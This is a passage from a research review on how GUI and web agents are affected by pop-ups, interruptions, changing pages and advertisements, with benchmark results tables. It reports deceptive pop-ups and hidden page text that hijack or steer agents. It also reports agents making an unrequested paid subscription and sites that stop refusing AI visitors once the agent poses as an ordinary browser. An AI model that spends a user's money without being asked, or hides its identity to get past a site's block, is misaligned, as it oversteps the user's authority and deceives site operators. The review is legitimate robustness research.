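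Average success ranged from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. Some of this gap could be chance, since the highest and lowest of ten scores will always differ somewhat. In half of the tasks, the target also came from the user's own content, and some of these targets may have been harder to find. On tasks where every user had the same target and instruction, the gap was 6.9 points.

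Park and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. The agents' completion rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower for steps on screens with user-specific content than for steps on screens that looked the same for everyone. This comparison probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The user-specific steps often involve finding one item in a long list, while the shared ones often involve pressing a standard button. Choosing from a list would be harder even if every user had the same list.

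When the agents failed, they had often chosen the wrong item before the right one came into view. In one case, an agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. The other items in such a list are distractors that resemble the target. Agents chose them more often when the target came from the user's own content and so had more similar neighbours.

Training on more users may help, but it can raise average success without making results more consistent across users. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on successful demonstrations raised its overall success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Park and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that compared attempts at the same task for different users and rewarded success on the user-specific steps. Overall success rose to 64.5%, and the share of tasks completed for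 all ten users rose to 27.5%. The test users were not part of this training, but the team had used earlier results for those users to choose the training tasks, so the gains may be smaller on a fresh set of tasks.

### Pages that change while the agent is deciding

All the tests so far keep the screen still while the model works out its answer. In practice, a page may finish loading or a banner may appear in that time. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents on five small tasks under three conditions. In the "paused" condition, the page doesn't change until the agent acts. In "replay", the agent receives new screenshots as the page changes, but an action that was right at the start still counts. In "live", the action has to be right when it reaches the application.

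One task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every paused and replay trial but in no live trial. In the live trials, it chose the right object and responded before the deadline, but clicked where the balloon had been.

The researchers compared three ways of handling such changes: keeping the agent's original action, running the model again on a newer screenshot, or keeping the action but updating its details, such as the click position, just before carrying it out. The table gives the number of successes in 100 live trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

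| Change during the model's response | Original action | Model run again | Action updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels, then stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Verification code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works if the page has stopped changing. If the page is still changing, rerunning can make matters worse, because it adds a delay of as much as 6.1 seconds, and by then the new answer is also out of date. Updating the position takes about a millisecond, but the updates used rules written for each task. They also can't help when the required action changes, as in one task where a buy signal became a sell signal.

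In these failures, the agent clicks where the target used to be because it relies on a screenshot that was correct a few seconds earlier. This can look like a positional prior, a habit from training of clicking in the usual place. The robot policy π0.5 had a similar problem when it carried out fifty movements before taking new images. Testing the agent on the final layout with the page paused would separate the two causes. An agent that had only acted on an old screenshot should then click correctly, while one with a positional prior would still tend to click in the usual place.

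## Pop-ups, overlays and other interruptions on screen

An overlay can interfere with an agent in three ways. Suppose an agent has to press "Submit" at the end of a form, and a window advertising a newsletter opens. The window may cover the button, so that the agent can't find it or clicks the window instead. It may leave "Submit" in full view but add a competing target, such as a large "Sign up" button. Or it may block clicks on the rest of the page until the agent closes the window.

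Many pop-ups do more than one of these things, but an agent's mistakes help show which one caused the failure. An agent that presses "Sign up" has chosen the competing target, while one that keeps pressing "Submit" has probably not recognized that it must close the window first.

A pop-up can disrupt an agent without hiding anything. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to 369 desktop tasks, including pop-ups, video subtitles, overlapping windows and a lost network connection. UI-TARS-1.5, the small open model from the previous section, sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was completely visible. In another case, a simulated accidental mouse press opened a menu, and the agent focused on the menu instead of finishing the file it was creating. These are selected examples from one model, so they don't show how often such failures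 occur.

### Correct, distracted and invalid actions

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted such mistakes in *Caution for the Environment*, an early test with non-malicious distractions. They gave ten models 1,198 artificial screenshots, each with a goal and something on screen that suggested a different one. In 662 of them, a pop-up box covered part of an online shop. The model had to choose one action, which the researchers called correct if it dismissed the box, distracted if it followed the box's suggestion, and invalid if the screen didn't allow it. The table gives results on the pop-up screenshots for five of the models.

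| Model | Correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| CogAgent | 52.7% | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| GLM-4v | 4.5% | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% |

GLM-4v and SeeClick failed in different ways, though a score with only two outcomes would make them look about equally bad. GLM-4v usually pressed the wrong button. SeeClick, a model trained specifically for interfaces, was rarely distracted because it rarely produced a usable action.

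Ma and colleagues then listed the available actions in the prompt, so the models no longer had to find them on the screen. SeeClick's share of correct actions rose to 78.3%, but GPT-4o's fell to 73.0%, and GPT-4o followed the pop-up 26.0% of the time, four times as often as before. Difficulty seeing the options therefore doesn't explain all the distracted actions, and some models could identify the button that closed the pop-up but still chose another.

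Fake search results, which compete with the right target but cover nothing, misled GPT-4o only 2.4% of the time. But the pop-up and search screenshots differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about which kind of harm is worse.

These models are now old. The test scored only one action per screenshot, so it did not measure recovery from mistakes. Every screenshot contained a distraction, so the scores do not show how much the distractions reduced performance.

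### Whole tasks with 42 kinds of noise

RealGUINoise, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues whose scoring methods appeared earlier, tests recovery by letting agents work through whole tasks. It has 207 tasks, of which 172 use saved copies of websites such as Amazon, Google and the BBC, and 35 use Android apps. The researchers ran each task with and without one of 42 kinds of "noise", which they sort into four groups:

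- Visual noise changes what the agent sees, for example by adding a cookie banner or shrinking the text.
- Temporal noise changes when information arrives. Examples are a slow page, a sudden redirect and an incoming phone call.
- Behavioural noise changes how the interface responds, as when a page demands a CAPTCHA or scrolls only in jumps.
- Logical noise makes the content misleading, ambiguous or contradictory.

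The test covers seven agent frameworks, the software that passes the screen to a model and carries out the model's actions. Six used GPT-5.5, which makes those frameworks easier to compare. The seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8.

Noise lowered Pass@3 for all seven agents. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in three runs. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. Self-Operating Computer had the highest Pass@3 both with and without noise, though its score fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. WebVoyager's score fell from 31.3% to 17.9%.

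The next table gives the results for each group of noise. The last column shows how much the agents' routes changed, measured by the edit count described earlier.

| Noise | Relative degradation in Pass@3 | Edits per clean step |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 16.0% | 1.15 |
| Behavioural | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Logical | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Temporal | 35.3% | 1.06 |

Visual noise caused the fewest task failures but changed the agents' routes the most. An agent that has to close a banner or search a distorted page takes extra steps, but it can still reach the goal if the page works normally underneath. Temporal noise includes error pages and a "retry" button that keeps leading back to the same error. The agent may then have to find another way to complete the task, and recognising what is on the screen is only a small part of that problem.

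Low sensitivity to visual noise does not always mean that an agent sees well. The seven frameworks receive different information about the screen:

| Framework | What the model receives | How it selects a target | Relative degradation, visual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output only | Tool calls | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
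| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshot, element text | Page element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | Page element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot, element list | Page element | 62.5% |

OpenManus did best under visual noise, but it received no images in this test, so a blurred or recoloured page could hardly affect it. Among the other six frameworks, the three that choose screen coordinates lost less performance than the three that pick from a list of elements. An overlay might add elements to that list or leave covered ones in it, and then the list would not match the visible screen. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory because the frameworks differ in many other ways.

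### Overlays and promotions

The average for visual noise is a poor estimate of the harm that pop-ups do. On the web, the group includes at least five kinds of overlay: cookie banners, autoplaying videos, embedded windows showing another page, invisible windows that intercept clicks, and pop-ups with a tiny close button. But it also includes about ten changes to fonts, spacing, colours or language. Blurring and greying the page, for example, caused almost no degradation, whereas the embedded window caused a relative degradation of 100%.

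Each of these figures rests on very few tasks. There were 172 web tasks, and the paper's appendix lists 39 web noise types, an average of between four and five tasks per type. The figure for the embedded window may therefore reflect failures on only a handful of tasks, and a second sample might give a much lower figure.

When agents succeeded both with and without the noise, the pop-up with a tiny close button changed their routes more than any other noise, at 1.60 edits per clean step. They evidently could get past it, but only with considerable extra effort. The figure for a text shadow, which leaves everything in place, was 0.24.

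On mobile, the "overlay" is a dark, half-transparent layer like a night mode, and the "promotion" is a full-screen advertisement that appears when the app opens. The overlay makes the screen harder to read but requires no action, while the promotion hides the app until the agent closes it. Wu and colleagues combine the results for both with those for smaller text and a rotated screen, under the label of mobile visual noise. Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5% of its completed tasks in this group, and AppAgent lost 62.5%.

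These percentages are imprecise because they come from few tasks. Both agents completed 14 of the 35 clean mobile tasks (40.0%). With noise, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three. If the tasks are spread evenly over the seven mobile noise types, the visual group has 20 tasks, and the published percentages fit each agent completing eight of them without noise. Noise would then have reduced Mobile-Agent-E's total to seven and AppAgent's to three. Incoming calls and notification banners each reduced success by 100%, but under the same assumption, each agent would have completed only about two tasks of each type without noise. The gap between the two agents is probably real, but the effect of a promotion alone remains uncertain.

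### Running out of steps

The ten-step limit in RealGUINoise also makes some delays count as failures. In one shopping task, an agent searching for a white dress clicked on a deceptive banner, which sent it to another page. It then tried to find the dress in the page's source code. It went back to the shop, typed "white dress" in the right box and submitted the search, but by then it had used all its steps. It might have finished with a few more.

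For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models on each task in a clean version and six altered ones. One of the altered versions opened pop-up windows with varying messages and ways of dismissing them. The agents received screenshots and the page's HTML code, and had up to 100 steps. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so agents get partial credit. The table covers five of the models and a group of computer science graduate students.

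| | Score, clean | Score, pop-ups | Average steps, clean | Average steps, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 50.3% | 48.6 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 49.0% | 49.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 39.8% | 66.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 42.3% | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 38.5% | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 9.7 |

Pop-ups lowered the score by an average of 10.9 percentage points across all eight models, a relative drop of about 20%, so more steps did not remove the problem. People needed fewer than three extra steps to deal with the pop-ups, while the models used between 6 and 18. The true difference is probably larger, because agents that reached the 100-step limit had to stop.

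The newer models in the table were not more robust. GPT-5.2 lost 15.7 points, the most of the eight, and o4-mini, released in early 2025, had the highest score in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the least, but it also had the lowest clean score, so its score had less room to fall.

Rotating elements, shifting their positions and changing text sizes lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, less than pop-ups did. Changing how buttons worked did much more harm than either. Scores fell by 27.7 points when some buttons needed a double click instead of a single one, and by 22.6 points even when the page displayed an instruction to double-click. The agents had to notice that their usual action no longer worked, as they must when a pop-up blocks the page, although nothing on these pages covered or competed with the target.

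### Pop-ups without a "Close" button

An agent that always presses "Close" can deal with many pop-ups without understanding them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, tested for this habit with 152 tasks in eight Android apps, including shops, maps and social networks. Their software waits until certain words appear on the screen and then opens a dialog, such as a low-battery warning or a permission request. The agent's answer affects what happens next. For example, if the agent refuses to let a map app use its location, the app shuts down, and if it agrees, it ends up in the phone's settings and has to navigate back.

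In one comparison, some dialogs offered an easy option, such as "Close" next to "Install Now", and others offered only the harder option. The researchers took the tasks each model had completed without interruptions and measured the share it could still complete with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96.2% of these tasks when it could close the dialog and 41.3% when it could not. For AgentCPM-GUI, a small model trained to operate phones, the figures were 82.4% and 9.3%. The two conditions covered different numbers of tasks, so the comparison may not be fully paired, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

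Closing a dialog also does not restore the app to its earlier state. In one example, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. It relied on its record of earlier steps, which showed the term as already entered, even though the search box on the screen now contained something else.

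The main results of D-GARA are less clear than they first appear. Converting the published percentages into numbers of tasks gives the following:

| Model | Completed without interruptions | Completed with interruptions | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |
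| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |

With interruptions, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks that it had completed without them, but it also completed 22 that it had failed. A low-battery warning is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of these gains probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, which must also account for some of the losses. McNemar's test gives GPT-4o a statistic of about 2.5, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, so its net drop of 8.6 points could be due to chance. AgentCPM-GUI's statistic is about 40, so interruptions almost certainly harmed it.

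Chen and colleagues rank the models partly by the share of previously completed tasks that they complete again, which is 66.7% for GPT-4o. This measure leaves out tasks that a model failed at first and then completed, so a model whose results vary a lot from run to run would look fragile even without interruptions.

### Why the measured harm differs so much

Published estimates of the share of an agent's successes lost to interruptions range from about a tenth to more than four-fifths. The highest come from *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on recorded tasks from websites and Windows programs. It compared 302 ordinary tasks with 197 that contained an advertisement, a cookie banner, a login page or one of four other problems. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 21.6% of the ordinary tasks and 4.7% of the disrupted ones, while CogAgent completed 14.4% and 2.1%.

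| Test | Range of relative degradation | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, pop-ups only | 10% to 28% | Share of checkpoints passed within 100 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | 12% to 55% | The app ends in the required state |
| Wu and colleagues | 14% to 79% | At least one of three runs succeeds within ten steps |
| Yang and colleagues, two interface models | 78% to 85% | Every action and location matches the recording |

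Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In GUI-Robust, an agent fails the whole task if it departs from the recorded solution once, even if its own route would have worked, so small losses in accuracy at each step add up. UI-TARS-1.5 chose the right action in 35.4% of steps on ordinary tasks and 28.9% on disrupted ones, a relative drop of 18%. Its accuracy in locating elements barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.8%, but its success on whole tasks fell by 78%. The two sets also contained different tasks, so some of the fall may have occurred because the disrupted tasks were harder even without the disruptions.

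A strict score can also mask the harm disruptions cause. Three general models, including GPT-4o, completed almost none of the ordinary tasks in GUI-Robust because they rarely located the right element. They completed none of the disrupted tasks, so their scores barely dropped.

The right response to an interruption varies as well. GUI-Robust gives models two extra actions, waiting and asking a person for help, and in some cases one of these is the only correct response. An agent that normally only clicks and types will fail these cases even if it can close every pop-up. In D-GARA, an agent could often continue by pressing "Close", and success rates fell sharply when that option was unavailable.

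The interruptions also differ in severity. More than 70% of those in D-GARA are warnings about the network, the battery or similar device problems, which an agent encounters once and can often dismiss. RealGUINoise includes pages that stall or redirect the agent. AgentHijack lets researchers adjust the content of a pop-up and the step at which an accidental mouse press occurs, so the same type of disturbance can be harder in one experiment than in another. A score for "robustness to pop-ups" therefore means little without a description of the pop-up and what the agent could do about it.

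### Unsafe actions and deceptive pop-ups

An interruption can also lead an agent to do something harmful. For each task in RealGUINoise, annotators listed unsafe actions and their consequences, and a run counts as safe if it contains none of them. Both mobile agents were safe in every clean run. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E was safe in 80.0% of runs and AppAgent in 54.3%. Claude Computer Use's share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web and desktop agents, although it completed almost as many tasks with visual noise as without.

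Some of the altered pages, but none of the clean ones, contain a trap that leads to a page reading "You are hijacked!", which stands in for real damage. The size of the drop in safety therefore depends on how many traps the researchers set and how careful the agent is. Minor and serious slips also count the same in the score.

Agents fall for pop-ups designed to deceive them more often than for ordinary ones. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) found that that year's models clicked such pop-ups 86% of the time. In a small test by Ma and colleagues with eight goals, GPT-4o followed an ordinary pop-up 5% of the time, but 33% to 40% of the time when the researchers reworded the buttons to mislead it.

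The closest figure for a newer model comes from the safety score of Claude Computer Use with Opus 4.8, which took at least one unsafe action in about 21% of its runs with noise. This does not show that agents have become four times as resistant to deception since 2024, because most of those runs contained no deceptive pop-up and Wu and colleagues did not tailor their alterations to any particular model. A direct comparison would require testing a current model on the 2024 pop-ups. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest models in these tests, already have stronger successors.

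## Advertisements and visually prominent items

Unlike the pop-ups in the previous section, many advertisements sit beside the page's content and don't block the agent from continuing. The agent may not notice an ad, or the ad may distract it from the user's request. An ad can also give the agent useful information, as when the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris and a banner offers one. Clicking an ad is therefore an error only if the ad doesn't fit the request.

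How an ad can affect an agent depends on the input the agent receives. An agent that receives a screenshot can see a picture of a button but not text hidden in the page's code. Other agents receive the document object model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the page's elements and their text. They can read almost nothing in an ad made of a single image with no text description. Agents that receive both have to match what they see to an element they can click. Some agents fetch a page's code without running a full browser, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that ads may never load for them.

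### Ads on a hotel-booking site

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, built a hotel-booking site with a banner and with sponsored listings that blended in with the ordinary ones. Four agents each attempted ten tasks ten times. Most of the tasks were requests for a romantic holiday. Three of the agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each run through Browser Use, which gives the model the page's structure. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

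The researchers then replaced the text banner with an image that contained all the wording, with a clickable button on top. The table shows how many clicks each agent made in 100 runs with each banner.

| Agent | Text banner: clicks on banner | Text banner: clicks on sponsored listings | Image banner: clicks on banner | Image banner: clicks on sponsored listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
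| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not reported | not reported |

Most clicks led to bookings. With the text banner, GPT-4o completed 56 of its 84 bookings through the banner, Claude 51 of 70, and Gemini 29 of 43.

The agents may have booked the advertised hotel because it suited most of the requests, not because the banner distracted them. The banner offered a romantic luxury stay in Paris with a candlelit dinner and a Valentine's discount. When the user asked for a cheap holiday or the cheapest one, the agents chose a hotel at €139 a night in 90% to 100% of runs, rather than the advertised hotel at €202. The site always carried ads, and the advertised hotel also appeared in the ordinary list, so the experiment can't show how many agents would have booked it without the banner.

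Stöckl and Nitu conclude that text generally influenced the agents more than images did. GPT-4o's results support this most clearly, since it mostly switched from the advertised hotel to a sponsored one when the banner was an image rather than text. Claude's banner clicks also fell by more than half, but it picked the same hotel from the ordinary list 24 times and mentioned details from the banner each time, so it had apparently read the image. Gemini clicked the image banner more often than the text one, but it also completed more bookings (70, up from 43 with the text banner), and the banner's share of them stayed at 67%.

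Words inside an image can also influence an agent's choice. For two tasks about Valentine's Day, the researchers added the Valentine's keyword to the image of a sponsored hotel. The effect was largest on Operator, the agent that reads pixels, whose selections of that hotel rose from 0 to 12 in 20 runs. Claude's rose from 0 to 8, GPT-4o's from 1 to 3, and Gemini's from 0 to 2. The agents probably responded to the match between the word and the request, since the hotel was the same before and after.

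### Banners that agents cannot recognise as clickable

Page code had a clearer effect in a second experiment, on a copy of the Austrian news site *Tiroler Tageszeitung*. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) ran ten tasks ten times with each of the same three models in Browser Use, 300 runs in total. They then tried variations with ten runs each, and also tested Operator on some of them. Mühle works for 506 Data & Performance GmbH, and the paper advises advertisers on making ads easier for agents to use.

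In some tasks, the agent had to take out a digital subscription. Banners at the sides of the page and a "Subscribe" link at the top all led to the subscription form. The table shows in how many of ten runs the agent clicked a side banner.

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image with a button drawn into it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
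| Image with a real button on top | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Image with an accessibility label in the code | 0 | 4 | 10 | not reported |
| Image with a text description placed off screen | 9 | 10 | 10 | not reported |

Adding the off-screen description changed nothing visible, yet the Browser Use agents went from ignoring the banner to clicking it almost every time. They had evidently ignored it before because the code did not identify it as something useful to click. Operator always used the "Subscribe" link. It may have seen the banners and preferred the link, which served the user just as well.

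With ten runs per condition, the difference between five and seven clicks is weak evidence of a real effect, because a true click rate of 50% would produce seven or more clicks about 17% of the time. The change from zero clicks to nine or ten is much too large to be chance.

Agents could also miss ads because of when or where they appeared. When a discount code appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video, the three Browser Use agents found it once in 30 runs, by luck, and Operator never did. If the page's code contained a text version, the Browser Use agents read that and ignored the video. In a rotating set of ads, Claude caught the third slide every time, but only because it was slow to act, whereas Operator deliberately used the controls to reach it. In a long feed, agents averaged between 0.7 and 2.5 scrolls, and none found a discount code on the tenth page.

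One promotion led the agents to spend money. The user had asked them to find and enter any competition on the site, and the only one required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude subscribed in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. In other tasks, where a subscription would only have made an article easier to read, none of the three bought one. The agents seem to have treated the payment as part of the task. This might have been wrong, because the user had not mentioned paying.

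### Background colour, size and position

Advertisements differ from ordinary items in both wording and appearance. To isolate the effect of appearance, Yu, Yu and colleagues (*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, 2026) restyled or moved one item without changing its text. They made 48 versions of the first item on each saved page from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. Four agents viewed the pages through screenshots, scrolled freely, and clicked on the item they judged best. Each agent made 50 attempts with each version.

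Coloured backgrounds raised the item's click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. The table shows the share of attempts in which each agent clicked the item.

| Version of the item | UI-TARS 7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6% | 32.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| Orange background | not reported | 41.0% | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Moved to the sidebar | 6.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 5.5% |
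| Moved to the end | 11% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The effect of a coloured background depended on the colour and the agent. A green background raised GLM's rate to 77.0%, but a purple one lowered it to 6.0%. Making the item's box 1.5 times as large raised Qwen's rate from 32.0% to 68.0%. Changes to fonts and text colour generally had little effect.

Blurring the product picture also had little effect on average. But blurring the whole box, including its text, by a single pixel lowered the rate for OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to 6.4%. So even agents that work only from screenshots seem to depend mainly on the text they can read.

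The agents' written reasoning partly explains these changes. The prompt told them to describe every item on the screen, and another model checked whether they had mentioned the altered one. OpenAI's agent mentioned it in 64.8% of attempts with the original design and 66.8% with the orange background, while its click rate rose by 13.2 points. The colour seems to have affected which item the agent chose more than which items it noticed. When the item was at the end of the page, the agent mentioned it in only 14.8% of attempts, probably because it often stopped scrolling too soon. In the sidebar, the agent mentioned the item in 45.0% of attempts but clicked it in only 5.5%, so not noticing the item explains only part of that drop.

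The sidebar result is less certain than the other two. Across all agents and sites, the p-value was 0.277 for the sidebar, compared with 0.0008 for the orange background and 0.0003 for the last position. The latter two would remain significant after a strict correction for the roughly 50 tests in the study. Some changes were impossible on some sites, so there may have been too few sidebar comparisons, and the sidebar average may cover fewer sites than the average for the original.

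### When the prominent item is the wrong choice

Whether a colour is a spurious cue depends on the instruction. If the user says "open the highlighted offer", colour is a core feature. If the user asks for the best laptop, an orange background is unrelated to the laptop's quality, and an agent that chooses that laptop more often because of the colour has a spurious preference. But the choice isn't necessarily wrong, because the user gave no criterion for judging it. If the user asks for the cheapest laptop and the agent chooses a more expensive one because of its orange background, the agent has failed to follow the stated criterion. Yu and colleagues tested only the open-ended request.

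In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a mock shopping page with eight products. When the user specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the newest models almost always chose it, wherever it was on the page. When the user asked for a good product without giving criteria, position had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. Two of the paper's five authors work at the company MyCustomAI.

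The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and tags to separate their influences on open choices. They fitted a model in which product j has a score Uⱼ and the agent chooses it with probability e^(Uⱼ) divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. A tag that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of choosing the product by e^β. For Claude, the "Overall Pick" tag had a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3%. The table gives the same calculation for all three models.

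| Tag on a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models were less likely to choose products with the "Sponsored" tag. An advertiser may still gain, because paying for a place in the top row can raise a product's odds of being chosen more than the tag lowers them. "Overall Pick" isn't clearly a spurious cue, since a shop's recommendation can be evidence of quality. The effects of position and tags persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so neither effect is purely visual. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

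Newer models show the same contrast between open and specific requests. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash pictures of shelves holding twelve products. When the models could choose any product, a yellow frame around one made them 4.4 to 5.8 times as likely to choose it. When the researchers described a need that only one product met, the models found that product on 90% to 96% of shelves, compared with 8% for guessing. Two of the three authors work at the company Intellicia.

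However, these were separate tests, and the researchers did not put the yellow frame around a product that failed to meet the stated need. Doing so would show directly whether prominence can override an instruction. The closest evidence comes from the hotel site, where requests for a cheap holiday nearly always overrode the banner. Few of those requests involved anything as hard to judge as quality or comfort, where prominence might have more influence.

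### Comparison with human attention

People also notice bright colours and large items sooner, according to the eye-tracking research that Yu and colleagues cite. They tend to ignore banners and sidebars, a habit called banner blindness. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested resembled people in all these respects, and the researchers suggest that agents and people have learned similar expectations about page layout. But the researchers did not test people on the same pages, so they could not compare the size of the effects in the two groups.

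Kim and colleagues compared the size of the shelf-position effect in models and in people, taking the human figures from earlier studies of choices from shelf photographs. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplied the models' odds of choosing it by 1.9 to 3.3, but people's by only about 1.1. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Claude and Qwen preferred the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. The two models were therefore favoring a position in the image rather than a shelf that is easier to see or reach.

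Agents can also ignore a banner for a different reason than people do. On the news site, text hidden in the page's code changed the behaviour of the Browser Use agents, but such text wouldn't make a person who has learned to skip banners start clicking them. Operator worked from the visible page and never clicked a side banner there, so its behaviour looks more like human banner blindness.

The click rates of people and agents are hard to compare directly. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a week of Google display ads for a jelly product drew 3,578 clicks from 974,423 views, a rate of 0.37%. Agents on the hotel site clicked the banner in 29% to 59% of runs when it contained text, but they were looking for a hotel and the banner offered one. Most people who saw the jelly ad were presumably doing something else.

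Choi and colleagues also had a small model, gpt-5-nano, simulate the people who saw the jelly ad. When the prompt didn't mention that most people ignore ads, the model predicted between 910,634 and 947,516 clicks, more than 250 times the real number. This suggests the model did not account for banner blindness by default when predicting human behaviour. It doesn't show that the model would click ads as often while carrying out its own task.

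### Newer models and live advertising

The models tested on the hotel and news sites date from 2024 and early 2025, and three of the four agents in the study by Yu and colleagues used small open models. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues tested much newer models, which chose products from single shelves and planned trips through a simulated shop. But these models worked from pictures instead of browsing web pages, and in the shelf tests they answered without reasoning first. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) also found that editing pictures of products, houses and hotels could substantially change the choices of nine leading vision-language models. None of these studies tested the strongest agents of late 2026 on long browsing tasks, where the same animated ad might appear on many pages.

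These studies did not use live advertising networks either, which select ads for each visitor and change them constantly. Saved or invented pages also leave out how real sites treat agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refuses visitors that identify themselves as AI, and that most of these refusals disappear if the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. Search Engine Land reported a marketing software company's warning that OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can click paid ads while looking like a human visitor. If so, advertisers may be unable to tell from their own records how often agents click.

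Some ads now reach agents as text in a tool's results rather than on a web page, so colour and size play no part. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues) examined servers that give agents access to tools such as shopping searches through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected had an explicit sponsored label. The penalty that Allouah and colleagues measured for the "Sponsored" tag would therefore not apply to most of these ads, unless the agent could recognise them without a label.

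## Methods that reduce reliance on spurious cues

Developers can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue by altering the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the right answer. They can also change the training loss, or limit the information that reaches the part of the model that chooses an answer or action. Researchers have tested most of the methods below on image classifiers or simulated control tasks, and only a few on physical robots or GUI agents.

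### Altering the training images

Domain randomisation varies the appearance of training scenes so that no single appearance goes with the right action. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested it on an agent that moves a point through a maze, giving 40% of the training data new background colours or colour gradients. Without randomisation, the agent reached its goal in 40 of 50 trials on the usual background and 24 of 50 on a strong colour gradient. With randomisation, it succeeded in 41 and 32 trials respectively. The two mildest background changes no longer reduced its success, but the strong gradient, which lay outside the range of the randomised backgrounds, still did. In LIBERO-Plus, extra recordings similarly helped robot policies much more with moved cameras than with moved targets, which the recordings did not include.

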